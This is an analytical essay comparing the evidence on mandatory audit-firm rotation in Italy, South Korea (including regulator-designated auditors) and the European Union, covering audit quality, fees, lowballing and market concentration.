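Cameran and colleagues attribute auditors' greater strictness in their last term to the fact that they can no longer be reappointed. A competing explanation is that by year seven the auditor knows the company. Under both explanations, audits should be better in later years, but the timing and form of the improvement should differ.

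| Evidence | Prediction if learning is the cause | Prediction if reappointment is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Most improvement early, between the first and second terms | Little improvement until the third term |
| Abnormal accruals | Closer to zero, whether positive or negative | Lower, whether positive or negative |
| Sanctions for poor audit work | Falling from the first term onward | About as common in the second term as in the first |
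| A single nine-year term with no renewals | Early years still worse | Early years about as strict as late ones |

In the accruals study, all three measures changed more between the second and third terms than between the first and second. This timing fits the reappointment explanation better than one based on auditors learning about the client. An auditor who has completed three audits should already know most of what matters about a client, so a seventh audit should add less than a second or third. But an auditor wants the next renewal just as much in year five as in year two, and has no renewal to seek in the third term.

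The estimates are too imprecise to settle the matter, however. The regressions compared the second and third terms with the first, but not with each other. Unadjusted averages of abnormal accruals fell in equal steps, from 1.1% of sales to 0.3% and then to −0.5%. Cameran and colleagues also replaced the three terms with a count of years served. Accruals again declined significantly, and this version explained the same 64% of the variation as the original. Slow, steady learning could produce such a decline.

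The direction of the accruals is more informative. An auditor who understands a company better should catch both understated and overstated profits, so abnormal accruals should shrink toward zero from both sides. Among accounts with positive abnormal accruals, the third-term figure was lower by 0.9% of sales, which is consistent with either explanation. Among accounts with negative ones, it was lower by 1.7%, which moved them further from zero and is hard to explain by learning. This seems more like the behavior of an auditor who has stopped worrying about the client's goodwill and started worrying about lawsuits, as in Lu and Sivaramakrishnan's model. The results also don't show whether these audits were more accurate or only more pessimistic.

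Even if learning is not the cause, the effect of losing reappointment is hard to separate from the effect of knowing that a competitor will soon take over and may find the auditor's mistakes. Cameran and colleagues treat the second as part of the same incentive. Arel, Brody and Pany's questionnaire had the same difficulty. The difference might matter to a regulator, since it could order an outside review without forcing any auditor to leave.

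The fee study does not help much in choosing between the two explanations, because it compared the first three years with all later ones and both explanations predict that difference. The extra hours show that new auditors made an effort, but an auditor can find a problem and still give way to the client.

Sanctions suggest that auditors learn about a client over time. Consob suspends audit partners when it suspects that they have not applied auditing standards properly. The accruals study cites figures from Cameran and Pettinicchio's *The Effect of Audit Firm Mandatory Rotation Rule* (2011), which show that 58% of suspensions concerned auditors in their first three years with a client and that the rate fell in each later term. Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation* reported earlier research at Bocconi University, which found that firms in their first year with a company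 were the most likely to receive a caution from the regulator.

First terms are also the most common, making up 39% of the observations in the accruals study. Compared with that baseline, the 58% would make suspensions in first terms about one and a half times as frequent as an even spread would imply. The true excess is probably somewhat smaller, because that sample left out companies that changed auditors early and therefore had more auditors in a first term. Suspensions are rare, so the 58% is based on few cases, and Consob may have examined audits more closely just after a change. Still, the reappointment explanation does not easily account for the drop between the first and second terms, since the auditor has a renewal to win in both.

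Both explanations may be right about different parts of the job. A suspension for failing to apply auditing standards mostly concerns how the auditor looked for problems, while accruals reflect how disagreements with management ended. New auditors may miss problems because they don't yet know the company, and departing auditors may insist on more because they have no reappointment to lose. If so, a term limit makes auditors worse at finding problems at the start of each term and stricter about reporting them at the end. The accruals evidence for stricter reporting is weaker than it looks, because abnormal accruals poorly predicted known audit failures in the work of Rajgopal and colleagues.

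Corbella, Florio and colleagues found the opposite pattern just after a change of auditor. In *Mandatory Auditor Rotation, Audit Fees and Audit Quality* (2012), they reported that audit quality improved on two measures of earnings manipulation. The improvement came from larger income-decreasing accruals. This fits the argument for a fresh look, because a new auditor's refusal to accept values its predecessor had approved would lead to such accruals. Total fees did not change, although audit-related fees became a larger share of them.

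The published version, *Audit firm rotation, audit fees and audit quality* (Corbella, Florio and colleagues, 2015), notes that a study of clients of the Big Four, the largest international audit firms, found no statistically significant association between rotation and audit quality. The two findings would be compatible if rotation mainly improved audits by smaller firms, which DeAngelo expected to be less independent. But the largest firms audited more than 90% of Italian listed companies in the mid-2000s, so any such improvement would affect few companies. The accruals study excluded clients of smaller firms, which could partly explain why it conflicts with the 2012 result.

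### A country where every listed company rotates

Italy's limit applies to every listed company, so researchers have no similar Italian companies without a limit to use as a comparison. Instead, they compare the early and late years of an auditor's tenure under the rule. This can show whether audits are better in year eight than in year two, but not whether they are better in an average year under a nine-year limit than in year fifteen without one, which is what a government considering a limit needs to know.

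Early and late years also differ for reasons unrelated to the auditor. Newly listed companies often have a first-term auditor, and new companies report less cautiously. In the accruals study, abnormal accruals were higher by 2.4% of sales around a stock-market listing, twice the size of the third-term effect. Cameran and colleagues adjusted for this and for the number of years since listing. But half the observations came from companies listed for six years or less, and the average company appeared in the data for about seven years, less than one full auditor's term. For many companies, the study therefore compares a young business with the same business a few years later.

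The sample also left out 173 observations from companies that changed auditors voluntarily. This made sense in a study of compulsory changes, but it may have removed cases where a company dropped its auditor at the end of year three for being strict. The auditors in the sample had won every renewal they sought, so the study cannot show how often auditors really risked dismissal.

Other countries make imperfect comparison groups because their laws and companies differ. Italy scores 6.22 on an index of auditors' exposure to lawsuits, the same as France and Germany, while the United States scores 15. Auditors with a greater fear of lawsuits may resist clients even when a renewal is at stake, which would leave less room for improvement in the last term. A single shareholder also held most of the votes in about 80% of the Italian observations, so the managers' wishes may have mattered less than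 the owner's. Florio (2024), in *A structured literature review of empirical research on mandatory auditor rotation*, reviewed 128 studies and found that results depended on the question, the method and the national rules. Researchers have only recently begun to compare countries directly.

Spain adopted a nine-year limit in 1988 and abolished it in 1995, before any company had been forced to change auditors. The accruals study cites Ruiz-Barbadillo and colleagues, who compared 1991–1994 with the following years and found no significant change in audit quality. The prospect of a limit alone seems to have made little difference, but no Spanish auditor had reached a compulsory final year, when the effect should be largest if the reappointment explanation is right.

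Italy's 2006 reform offers a more direct test. It removed the renewals at years three and six but kept the nine-year limit, so audits in the first six years should have become stricter if reappointment was the problem, and stayed weaker if auditors were still learning. Cameran and colleagues expected the reform to improve early audits. However, Italian companies had just adopted international accounting standards, which changed how they measured profit and led the accruals study to stop at 2004. The new law also required a change of lead partner after six years, so a new partner arrives in year seven, when the old third term began. A before-and-after comparison would have to separate that partner's effect from the loss of the renewals.

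## South Korea's two systems: a term limit, then state-appointed auditors

Italian companies choose their own next auditor when the nine-year limit runs out. South Korea had a similar term limit from 2006 to 2010, and has since adopted a stricter system in which the regulator chooses the auditor. That system is based on a law that took effect in November 2018, and the government plans to reconsider the whole system in 2027.

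### A six-year limit that lasted five years

The Korean regulator assigned auditors to all listed companies until 1982, when the government let companies choose their own. Choi, Lim and Mali trace the rules that followed in *Mandatory audit firm rotation and Big4 effect on audit quality* (2017). From 1997, companies had to keep an auditor for at least three years, and the partner in charge had to change after five. Scandals at Kia and Korean Air led the regulator to shorten the partner's limit to three years in 2001. In 2003 SK Global, the trading arm of the SK group, turned out to have overstated its earnings by 1.5 trillion won, and investigators blamed doctored accounts for the 1999 collapse of the Daewoo group. The regulator decided that changing partners was not enough and announced that, starting in 2006, listed companies would have to change audit firms every six years.

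The limit ended in 2010. Korea was adopting international accounting standards, and companies complained about the cost of two overlapping rotation rules. Because the limit lasted only five years, no auditor hired under it reached the end of a six-year term. The audit firms that had to leave had started earlier, in one case 25 years earlier. The Korean evidence therefore mostly covers the first few years after a forced change, whereas the Italian studies could cover complete terms.

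### Accounts after a forced change

Korean companies disclosed their audit fees and hours. *The Effect of Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation on Audit Quality* (Kwon, Lim and Simnett, 2014) compared forced changes of auditor with long engagements before the rule took effect in 2006, and with voluntary changes afterward. Abnormal accruals did not differ significantly in either comparison. Audit fees after a forced change were significantly higher than fees before the rule, but lower than what other companies were then paying auditors who stayed. That discount looks like lowballing, as in Italy.

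Fees and hours also rose at companies that had not been forced to change auditors. Kwon and colleagues infer from this that the rule affected the whole market. Auditors may have worked harder because a competitor would eventually take over their clients. But the rule applied to nearly every listed company, so anything else that made Korean audits more expensive after 2006 would have produced the same pattern.

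Choi and colleagues found worse results. They studied 334 companies that had to change auditors between 2006 and 2009, and compared their accounts after the change with their own from the previous six years and with those of companies that had changed voluntarily. They calculated abnormal accruals with two standard formulas, and looked at both the signed and absolute values. After a forced change, the absolute values were higher than in the same companies' earlier years by about 3% of total assets, and higher than at companies that changed voluntarily by 1.9% to 2.6%. The signed values, in which overstated and understated profits can cancel out, mostly did not differ significantly.

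We would expect this result if new auditors did not yet know the company and missed errors in both directions. Mere leniency toward managers would have raised the signed figures. The financial crisis could instead explain the result, since 205 of the 334 changes took place in 2008 or 2009, when business disruption could have made accruals more extreme. However, the voluntary changers went through the same crisis, so it probably does not explain the whole difference.

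The same data can test the Italian finding that auditors become stricter once they cannot be reappointed. Most Korean auditors knew during their last three years that they would have to leave, but abnormal accruals in those years were not unusual on three of the four measures. Under one formula, the signed average was 2.6% of assets in the final three years, compared with 2.4% in the three years before them and 3.7% after the change. The regulator announced the limit only in 2003, so some auditors learned partway through their final three years that they would have to leave. The result is still evidence against the idea that a fixed end date makes an auditor tougher.

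In *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation And Audit Quality*, Kim, Lee and Lee (2015) looked only at first-year audits and reached the opposite conclusion about the rule. Auditors who arrived because of the limit were more likely than voluntarily hired ones to give a distressed company its first going-concern opinion, a warning that the company may not survive. Their clients also had lower abnormal accruals. The going-concern result is better evidence of independence than the accruals because the auditor alone decides whether to issue the opinion. But the comparison is weak because a company that changes auditors by choice may be looking for a lenient one, which would make even an ordinary auditor seem strict. Earlier Korean research is also inconclusive. Of six studies that Kim, Lee and Lee review, two favor the rule and four are neutral or unfavorable.

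The absolute size of abnormal accruals rose by 1.6 to 2.1 percentage points less at companies that moved from a smaller audit firm to one of the Big Four. That estimate is imprecise, and only 85 of the 334 companies made such a move, while 145 switched from one Big Four firm to another. The term limit forced the old auditor out but let the company choose the next one, who would then want the company's approval at the end of year three.

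### Appointed auditors for suspect companies

Korea had already taken that choice away from some companies. In 1991 it introduced designation as an exception to free choice, according to Ryu's *The Effect Of Auditor Designation On Audit Opinion*. The regulator appointed auditors for companies that seemed likely to manipulate their accounts. These companies had to replace their current auditor with the appointed one and keep it, typically for one to three years.

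Kim and Yi (2009), in *Does auditor designation by the regulatory authority improve audit quality?*, found significantly lower abnormal accruals at companies with designated auditors than at companies that chose their own. Accruals were also lower at companies that were assigned a new auditor than at companies that changed auditors voluntarily. This second comparison is more useful because the auditor is new in both groups and the main difference is who appointed the auditor. But it shares a weakness with the comparison in Kim, Lee and Lee, because some of the companies that changed voluntarily may have been looking for a lenient auditor. A company that knows it is under suspicion may also clean up its accounts whoever audits them.

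One way around these problems is to follow the same companies in and out of designation. Bae, Kallapur and Rho (2021) did this in *Does Regulator Selection of Auditors Improve Audit Quality?* and found no improvement during the designated years in audit hours, the absolute size of abnormal accruals, how often auditors qualified their opinions, or how often companies just met or beat an earnings target. Kim and Yi were interested in inflated profits, for which lower accruals are a sign of success even if they move further below zero. Both findings could be right if designated auditors were more cautious but no more accurate.

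Designation under this older rule was also a weak test of what happens when companies can't choose their auditors. An appointment often lasted only a year or two, and an auditor who hoped the company would hire it afterward still had a reason to please it. The regulator appointed auditors when a company looked troubled, so the designated years may have been harder to audit.

Other evidence leans toward a benefit. *Assigned Auditors and Market Valuation* covers more than 4,000 annual results from 1994 to 2002. Investors responded more favorably to positive earnings when the regulator had assigned the auditor, but the assignment made no significant difference for losses. This makes sense because investors have more reason to doubt a profit than a loss. In *The effects of auditor designation by the regulator on auditor decisions*, Korean auditors considered a hypothetical company that might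 have to write down an asset. The results suggest that appointment by the regulator may reduce aggressive accounting choices and bring auditors closer to agreement. Similarly, in a 2004 laboratory experiment by Mayhew and Pike, auditors gave up their independence less often when investors, rather than managers, hired and fired them.

### Daewoo Shipbuilding and the 2018 law

An accounting scandal at Daewoo Shipbuilding & Marine Engineering led South Korea to extend auditor designation to ordinary companies. The shipbuilder had once been part of the Daewoo group, and the state-owned Korea Development Bank controlled it. In 2015 it disclosed losses of trillions of won, largely on offshore oil and gas projects. It had hidden such losses by underestimating what its projects would cost to finish.

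Suppose a shipbuilder agrees to build a platform for 100 and has spent 40 so far. If it expects a total cost of 80, it treats the project as half finished, records revenue of 50, and reports a profit of 10. If the true total will be 120, accounting rules require it to report the whole loss of 20 immediately, even though the project is only a third finished. An auditor can catch the overly optimistic estimate only by challenging the engineers' and managers' forecasts.

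Deloitte Anjin gave clean opinions on Daewoo Shipbuilding's accounts for 2013 and 2014, but the company later restated its profits for those years as losses. In 2017 the regulator barred Anjin from taking new audit business for a year. Anjin had been the auditor only since 2010, so a six-year limit would not have removed it before the losses came out. Long tenure therefore did not obviously explain the failure, and reformers turned to the company's power to choose its auditor.

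Legislators rewrote the External Audit Act in October 2017, and the new version took effect in November 2018. A listed company may choose its auditor for six consecutive years. The Securities and Futures Commission, part of the country's main financial regulator, the Financial Services Commission (FSC), then appoints the auditor for the next three. The first of these appointments covered 2020 to 2022. The effect of state appointment is difficult to isolate because the same reform also set standard audit hours by company size and industry and required auditors to examine internal controls more thoroughly.

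### Conflicting results from the new system

The FSC commissioned the Korean Accounting Association to evaluate the reforms. The resulting 2023 study found no clear improvement in audit quality, according to Asia Economy's *Korean Accounting Association Announces Research Results on Three Major Accounting Reform Systems*. Two later studies were more favorable. *Audit Quality under Periodic Auditor Designation* (2025) used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change at designated companies with the change at others over the same period. Kim and Kim, in *Does Periodic Audit Firm Designation Improve Financial Reporting Quality?* (2026), looked mainly at earnings smoothing, or moving profit between years to make results look steady.

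| Study | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Korean Accounting Association, as reported by Asia Economy | Averages before and after three simultaneous reforms; abnormal accruals and auditors' corrections | Fees and hours up sharply; no clear gain in quality |
| The difference-in-differences study | Designated and other companies compared before and after 2020, and again after designation ended | Quality up under designation and down afterward |
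| Kim and Kim | Association between designation and earnings smoothing, repeated with other measures | Better reporting, to a degree that depended on the auditor's characteristics |

Audits clearly became more expensive. The average audit took 1,553 hours in 2017 and 2,149 in 2021, an increase of 38.4%. The average fee rose 84.1%, from 116 million won to 213 million, so companies were paying about a third more per hour. At companies entering periodic designation, fees rose by 44.85% between 2019 and 2020, going from below what other companies paid to above it. Companies told the Korean Accounting Association's researchers that designated auditors were exploiting clients that could not switch auditors. Some of the increase may instead have corrected fees that were too low to pay for a proper audit.

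The Korean Accounting Association's evidence on quality is harder to interpret. Abnormal accruals fell in 2019 and 2020, but the first periodic appointments started only in 2020. Auditors also made companies correct their draft accounts more often after the reforms. These corrections are a promising measure because, unlike accruals, they show what the auditor changed. But the researchers counted more corrections as a success for designation and fewer as a success for the internal-control reform. Companies also fairly objected that the study could not distinguish corrections of real misstatements from those made out of excessive caution, a problem that affects much of the research on rotation.

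The difference-in-differences design deals better with simultaneous reforms, because the other changes affected both groups of companies. It assumes that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel. The earlier gap in fees is a reason to doubt this, since companies that had been buying cheap audits had more room to improve. Still, the design provides stronger evidence about designation than national averages do. Kim and Kim's result adds some support, but the association they report is with a new auditor, a new appointing authority and a higher fee combined.

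### Replacing the auditor or taking away the choice

The 2023 study found that abnormal accruals fell in the year before designation, while the company's chosen auditor was still in place. Companies argued that the outgoing auditor had become careful because another firm was about to take over, so the benefit came from replacement rather than the regulator's involvement. Chung's doctoral dissertation at Purdue University had found a similar effect of the older system. After legislators passed the designation requirement, accruals fell at companies likely to face a forced change.

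In both cases, though, the outgoing auditor could expect a successor that the client had not chosen. Under the 2006 limit, the client would choose the successor, and auditors nearing the end of their terms did not become noticeably stricter. An auditor may worry less about a successor hired by the same managers. This compares different periods and measures, so it only hints that even the fear of being replaced depends partly on who appoints the successor.

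The 2025 study offers a better test because a company can get a new auditor both when designation begins and when it ends. Audit quality rose when designation began and the regulator chose the auditor. It fell when designation ended and the company chose, most visibly between the last designated year and the first year of free choice. Neither a fresh look nor lost knowledge can explain both results alone, because a fresh look should have raised quality both times and lost knowledge should have lowered it.

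However, the same study found that designated auditors did no better overall than freely chosen auditors who had served for the same number of years. They did better only where they put in more effort. Designation may therefore improve audits partly by adding hours, since the auditor can charge for more of them when the company cannot threaten to leave. Korea's standard audit hours are an attempt to get those extra hours without having the regulator choose the auditor. The Korean Accounting Association found that audit quality tended to improve as hours increased, but it could not establish that the standard was responsible.

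### Price cuts and the 2027 review

Designation lasts three years, after which the company can again choose its auditor and negotiate the fee. *Does Excellence in Corporate Governance Restrain Audit Fee Discounting* (2025) examined companies whose appointed auditors had served from 2020 to 2022. Fees dropped significantly when these companies returned to free choice in 2023. The drop is more worrying alongside the fall in quality that the difference-in-differences study found, since lower fees alone could mean that designated auditors had been overcharging.

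The discount was significantly smaller at companies with an audit committee, a group of directors who oversee the audit on behalf of the board. The people who choose a company's auditor don't all have the same interests. Managers want an auditor who will accept their figures, but independent directors gain less from that and may refuse a bid too low to cover the work.

Under rules that took effect in May 2025, well-governed companies can defer designation by three years, so they choose their own auditor for nine years before the regulator appoints one for three (Asia Economy, *"Auditor Designation Deferral" for Companies with Excellent Accounting and Audit Governance*, 2025). An evaluation committee judges applicants on 17 criteria, such as the independence of the audit function and the transparency of the auditor's appointment. Treating these companies differently is sensible if the problem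 is managers choosing their own examiner, but less helpful if designated audits were better mainly because they took longer.

Price competition had become a public dispute by 2026. In June the head of the Korean Institute of Certified Public Accountants, Choi Woon-yeol, argued that designation had improved audits but that excessive competition followed when it ended. Metro Seoul's *Choi Woon-yeol: "We Must Stop Excessive Competition That Damages Audit Quality"* (2026) reports that he suggested the regulator consider barring firms from designated work if they bid too low. The institute has a financial interest in the issue because its members benefit from higher fees. *Accountants' Institute Acts Against "Dumping" of Audit Fees* (Kim, 2026) reports that in October the institute moved to request special inspections by the financial supervisor.

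The FSC shares some of this concern. Park (2026), in *FSC to Check Companies Whose Audit Hours Fell Sharply*, reports that the FSC would begin reviewing these companies' accounts before the end of the year. Audit firms were competing on price, and clients were demanding lower fees because auditors now use AI. A fall in hours is also ambiguous, because software may have replaced some of the work.

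The system is still running, and about 2,700 companies had to file the information for new appointments by mid-September 2026, according to Edaily's *Financial Supervisor Issues Guidance on Auditor Designation Filings* (2026). But Edaily's *Ahead of Ground-Up Review of Periodic Designation, FSC Begins Inspecting Low-Priced Audits* (2026) reports that the authorities will begin a full review in 2027. It cites research that found much higher fees but no confirmed gain in quality, and the risk that cheap bids will return after each designated term. Abolishing designation would return every appointment to the companies, while making it permanent would end the cycle of price cuts but leave companies with no way to resist high fees. Giving the choice to independent audit committees would avoid both problems, provided managers do not control the committees.

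## The European Union's ten-year limit since 2016

The European Union, like Italy, lets companies choose their auditors, but it regulates how they search for the next one. National governments can shorten the ten-year limit or more than double it. These national differences should help researchers work out what rotation does, but the EU changed several other audit rules at the same time, which makes the effect of rotation harder to isolate.

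### Ten years, with exceptions

*Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) applies to public-interest entities, which are mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, though a government can add other companies it considers important enough. Since June 2016, such a company may keep an audit firm for at most ten years, after which the firm may not audit it again for four years. If the firm leaves for less than four years and returns, its earlier years still count toward the limit, according to CEAOB, the committee of Europe's national audit regulators.

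A government may set a limit below ten years. It may also allow up to 20 years if the company puts the audit out to public tender when the first ten end, or up to 24 if the company then appoints at least two firms to audit it together. In exceptional cases the national regulator can add another two years.

Larger companies must run a formal selection process. The audit committee has to recommend at least two candidates and justify its preference, and the company can't exclude a firm for having a small market share. The outgoing auditor must give its successor a handover file.

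*EU Statutory Audit Reform* (Willekens, Dekeyser and Simac, 2019), a study for the European Parliament, counted 17 versions of the limit among the 28 member countries at the time. The table gives some of the general rules in force in November 2018. Several countries had special rules for banks.

| Country | Basic limit in years | Total with a tender | Total with a joint audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland | 5 | No extension | No extension |
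| Bulgaria | 7 | No extension | No extension |
| Netherlands | 10 | No extension | No extension |
| Spain | 10 | No extension | 14 |
| Belgium | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| Germany | 10 | 20 | 24 |

The current auditor can keep the job by bidding in the tender and winning. For a German manufacturer in 2018, the rule was therefore closer to a compulsory tender after ten years than to a compulsory change of auditor.

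### Why ten years, and why the United States set no limit

In 2011, the European Commission proposed a limit of six years, or nine with a joint audit. The Parliament preferred 14, and the Council, which represents national governments, suggested ten. Widmann, Follert and Wolz (2021), in *On the Political Decision of Audit Market Regulation*, point out that ten is exactly halfway between six and 14. They suspect a political compromise, and they found nothing in earlier research to justify the number. One German study found weaker audits in the first three years and no significant change after the seventh. Another study, covering six countries, found that earnings manipulation was lowest at seven years, but the statistical support was weak.

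This account of how the EU arrived at ten years is persuasive, but it is weaker as an objection to the limit, because any exact number, including eight or twelve, would be somewhat arbitrary.

Widmann and colleagues also collected 11,834 annual observations from 1,896 listed companies outside finance, covering 2008 to 2017. Average tenure peaked at 8.67 years in 2014. This average counts only the years each auditor had served so far, so it implies that many auditors were staying far longer than ten years. If every company kept each auditor for exactly ten years, and the changes were spread evenly over time, average tenure would be only 5.5 years. Nearly 30% of the companies had already exceeded their country's new limit in 2014. At the extreme, PwC had audited the German manufacturer Rheinmetall for 91 years by 2017. A ten-year limit could therefore affect many companies even when average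 tenure is below ten years, whereas Widmann and colleagues argue that a limit substantially changes the market only if average tenure exceeds it.

The United States considered a limit at about the same time and rejected it. When the PCAOB asked for comments on rotation in August 2011, board member Hanson urged caution in *Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation* (2011). In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the board from requiring rotation, according to Marcum's *U.S. House of Representatives Blocks Mandatory Auditor Rotation* (2013). The Senate had not taken up the bill when the Journal of Accountancy (2013) covered the vote. The magazine quoted Barry Melancon, head of the American Institute of CPAs, who argued that nobody had shown rotation would improve audits. The PCAOB dropped the idea in February 2014. NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says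 board won’t push on audit rotation* reports that its chairman told the SEC the board had no active project on term limits.

The EU adopted its regulation two months later. Europe and the United States had much the same research to go on and differed mostly in how they responded to its gaps. American opponents treated the lack of proof as a reason to leave companies alone. European legislators had just watched banks fail soon after receiving clean audit opinions, and wanted to act. They did so even though 71% of participants in the Commission's 2010 consultation opposed rotation, according to a count cited by Widmann and colleagues. A Commission official later spoke, however, of very strong support from investors.

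### Dutch companies that changed early

The Netherlands adopted its own eight-year limit in 2012, to take effect in 2014. The government postponed it to 2016 and then dropped it in favor of the EU's ten years, but by then most companies had acted. Of 114 Dutch companies listed in Amsterdam, 74 changed audit firms at least once in the financial years 2012 to 2016.

Dutch researchers compared the outgoing auditor's last year and the new auditor's first year with ordinary years. They looked for seven signs of a strict auditor, such as a qualified opinion, a late annual report, or a profit warning or asset write-down. The only significant difference was that companies were less likely to issue a profit warning or write down an asset in the outgoing auditor's last year.

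The researchers had expected the opposite, which would have fit the Italian accruals study, where auditors seemed stricter once they had no renewal to win. However, the Dutch result is weak. The researchers also looked separately at the year in which shareholders approved the new auditor, so seven signs and three special kinds of year gave 21 possible comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about one would look significant by chance. Profit warnings and write-downs also depend mostly on how the business is doing.

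The best-known Dutch finding, that errors are more likely in first-year audits, comes from opinions in a 2017 survey, not a count of errors. The researchers questioned auditors, companies, regulators and investors, and 278 people answered at least one question. A significant majority thought that mistakes were more likely in a first-year audit and that its quality was no higher. Auditors of public-interest entities were especially negative about first-year quality. They have a commercial reason to dislike rotation, but they also know first-year audits better than anyone.

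European auditors now have to describe key audit matters in their reports, which are the issues that needed the most attention. In 17 of the 74 first-year audits, the new auditor listed its own unfamiliarity with the company as a key audit matter. One survey respondent estimated that an auditor needs three years to understand a company properly, then has four balanced years, and spends the last two preparing to leave. If that is typical, an auditor is at its best for less than half of the engagement.

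Audit fees at the 25 companies in the AEX, the main Dutch share index, fell by an average of 9.4% in the year the companies changed auditors. At other listed companies they rose by an average of 16.3%, but the median rise was only 0.9%, so a few very large increases account for most of the average. The researchers call the discount a "trophy client effect", because audit firms want well-known names on their client lists. One respondent claimed that first-year bids for public-interest entities were often 50% below cost.

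Such a discount doesn't prove that the auditor did less work, since new auditors in Italy also charged less but worked more hours. But Dutch law had barred auditors from selling other services to these clients since 2013, so a firm could not recover its losses through consulting. It had to charge more for later audits, spend less on the work or accept the loss. At least one company told its shareholders that it had used the change of auditor to cut the scope of the audit to the legal minimum.

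Even so, most respondents supported a maximum term, and most agreed with the Dutch decision not to allow 20 years. They believed the new rules made auditors more independent and skeptical, but disagreed about whether audits had improved. These views are compatible because an auditor can become more willing to object while knowing less about what to object to. The level of support is hard to interpret because the Dutch investors' association paid for the data collection and its members were among those surveyed, while auditors, who generally dislike rotation, were also a large group.

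Many respondents wanted a better handover file, but one objected that a heavily regulated handover defeats the purpose of a fresh perspective. The objection seems right for only some of the file's contents. A list of subsidiaries, contracts and past errors saves the new auditor time at little risk. Passing on the old auditor's opinion of which risks are serious is more dangerous, because the new auditor may adopt it and then overlook the same things the old auditor did.

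### What the staggered rules can reveal

The EU phased in the limit to prevent thousands of companies from changing auditors at once. Willekens and colleagues describe three groups:

| When the auditor started | When the company must stop renewing |
|---|---|
| Before mid-June 1994 | June 2020 |
| Mid-June 1994 to mid-June 2003 | June 2023 |
| Mid-June 2003 to mid-June 2014 | When the national limit runs out |

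Oddly, in a country without extensions, an auditor hired in 2006 reached its limit in 2016, while one hired in 1985 could stay until 2020.

The cutoff dates help researchers isolate the effect of a new auditor. Suppose two similar companies hired their auditors in May and July 1994. The first must change auditors from June 2020, but the second can wait until June 2023. For up to three years, one has a new auditor and the other a long-serving one, in the same economy and under the same laws. If the first company's accounts improve relative to the second's, the new auditor is probably the reason. However, few companies are this close to the cutoff, and some will have changed early. The comparison would also show the effect of replacing an auditor after about 26 years, which may be quite different from the effect after ten.

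Willekens and colleagues compared countries with strict and flexible versions of the limit from 2013 to 2017. In strict countries, the market became less concentrated and the Big Four lost some of their share, especially in finance. In flexible countries, concentration and the Big Four's share didn't change much. Companies in both groups switched auditors more often. On its face, this suggests that a strict limit opens the market a little.

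Comparing strict and flexible countries does not isolate the effect of rotation, because governments chose their own rules, and those that were strict about rotation tended to be strict about other things. The same reform banned auditors from selling many consulting services to their clients and capped fees for the rest, normally at 70% of the audit fee. It also required longer audit reports and gave regulators more powers. Governments could relax the ban for minor tax and valuation work. According to the national rules listed by Willekens and colleagues, four of the nine countries with no general extension of the rotation limit chose not to relax it, compared with two of the other 19. A smaller audit firm in Poland or the Netherlands might therefore have won a client because rotation forced out the old auditor, or because the old auditor preferred to keep its consulting work.

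The data also end in 2017, when the longest-serving auditors still had three to six years left, so many of the auditor changes came before the law required them. Companies that change early may differ from those that wait until they have to.

*Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) uses three comparison groups to deal with some of these problems. The first is privately held companies, which did not have to rotate auditors. The other two are the United States and Italy. Italy is the most interesting of the three because it already had a limit, so the reform changed its rules on consulting and reporting but added no rotation requirement. If concentration had fallen further in the rest of the EU than in Italy, rotation would be a likelier cause than the other rules. Each group has drawbacks. For example, the same firms audit both publicly and privately held companies, so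 a change in one market can affect the other. But the drawbacks differ, which makes the overall result more credible. The paper estimates that concentration fell little or not at all.

There is much less good evidence on audit quality, and Willekens and colleagues left open whether the reform had improved it. The European Commission's *Study on the Audit Directive* (2022) concludes that auditors became more independent. Audit committee members believed that rotation had also improved quality and competition, and auditors agreed to a lesser extent. These opinions are useful, but an audit committee that has just spent months choosing a new auditor is not a neutral judge of the result. The same study found at least one deficiency in about two-thirds of auditors' reports to audit committees.

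Key audit matters, the risks that auditors report, offer a less subjective measure. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh‐look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, uses them to test whether new auditors bring a fresh perspective to European companies. A new auditor that reports different risks has at least not copied its predecessor's list. But the new list may be worse, and an auditor that reports the same risks may have examined them more carefully.

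The evidence on costs is mixed. Willekens and colleagues found that average audit costs rose modestly after the reform, which they attribute to longer hours and the complexity of auditing multinational groups. In the Commission's study, most companies that had not previously held regular tenders paid less. Both findings could be true if a first tender brings a discount while audits become more demanding.

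For now the limit looks secure. In a September 2025 keynote speech, the EU's commissioner for financial services saw no compelling case for far-reaching changes to the audit rules (Albuquerque, 2025). She cited feedback that the rules had improved quality, independence and competition, although the Commission's own study had concluded that the reform did not affect competition as intended. She was more worried about supervision. Some national regulators can search offices and seize documents while others cannot, and some lack the experienced staff to inspect enough audits. In March 2026 CEAOB (2026) discussed its response to a Commission consultation on strengthening supervision. Supervision may matter more for audit quality than the exact length of the term, since an auditor who expects an inspection has a reason to be careful every year.

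### A small pool of successors

In 2018 the Big Four carried out about two-thirds of the EU's audits of public-interest entities and earned over 90% of the revenue, according to the Jacques Delors Centre's *Give us the tools and we'll finish the job*. Little has changed since, and Forvis Mazars' *Audit fees benchmark of listed PIEs in the EU* (2025) puts their share of listed companies' audit fees above 90%. Forvis Mazars competes with the Big Four and would benefit from rules against them, but other sources agree. *EU audit reform* (Gorry, 2024) reports that the Commission's review of 2019 to 2021 found the same dominance and limited choice. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) adds that the number of auditors and audit firms has fallen significantly.

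Rotation alone does little to reduce market concentration. If Deloitte and KPMG exchange two clients of the same size, both clients have obeyed the rule and the market is as concentrated as before. Willekens and colleagues found that most changes were between firms of the same type, even in countries with strict rules. The Commission's study found that smaller firms are often invited to bid, but are less likely to take part or win when the company is large and complex.

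The Jacques Delors Centre gives several reasons why smaller firms struggle to compete for large companies' audits. A multinational wants one firm that can audit all its subsidiaries. Bids are expensive to prepare, and smaller firms can't afford to lose money on the first few years of an audit. Some rules meant to protect independence also work against them. An auditor may not earn more than 15% of its income from a single public-interest client, and a small firm would quickly reach that limit with a large company. Partner rotation can force a small firm to give up an audit because it has nobody else to lead it. In the Netherlands, two smaller firms left this part of the market in 2019 and a third announced it would.

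A large bank that has to replace its Big Four auditor has three realistic candidates. If one of those three designs the bank's internal controls, it can't take over the audit unless it gives up that work first. With two candidates left, the audit committee can still fill its compulsory shortlist of two, but it has little choice.

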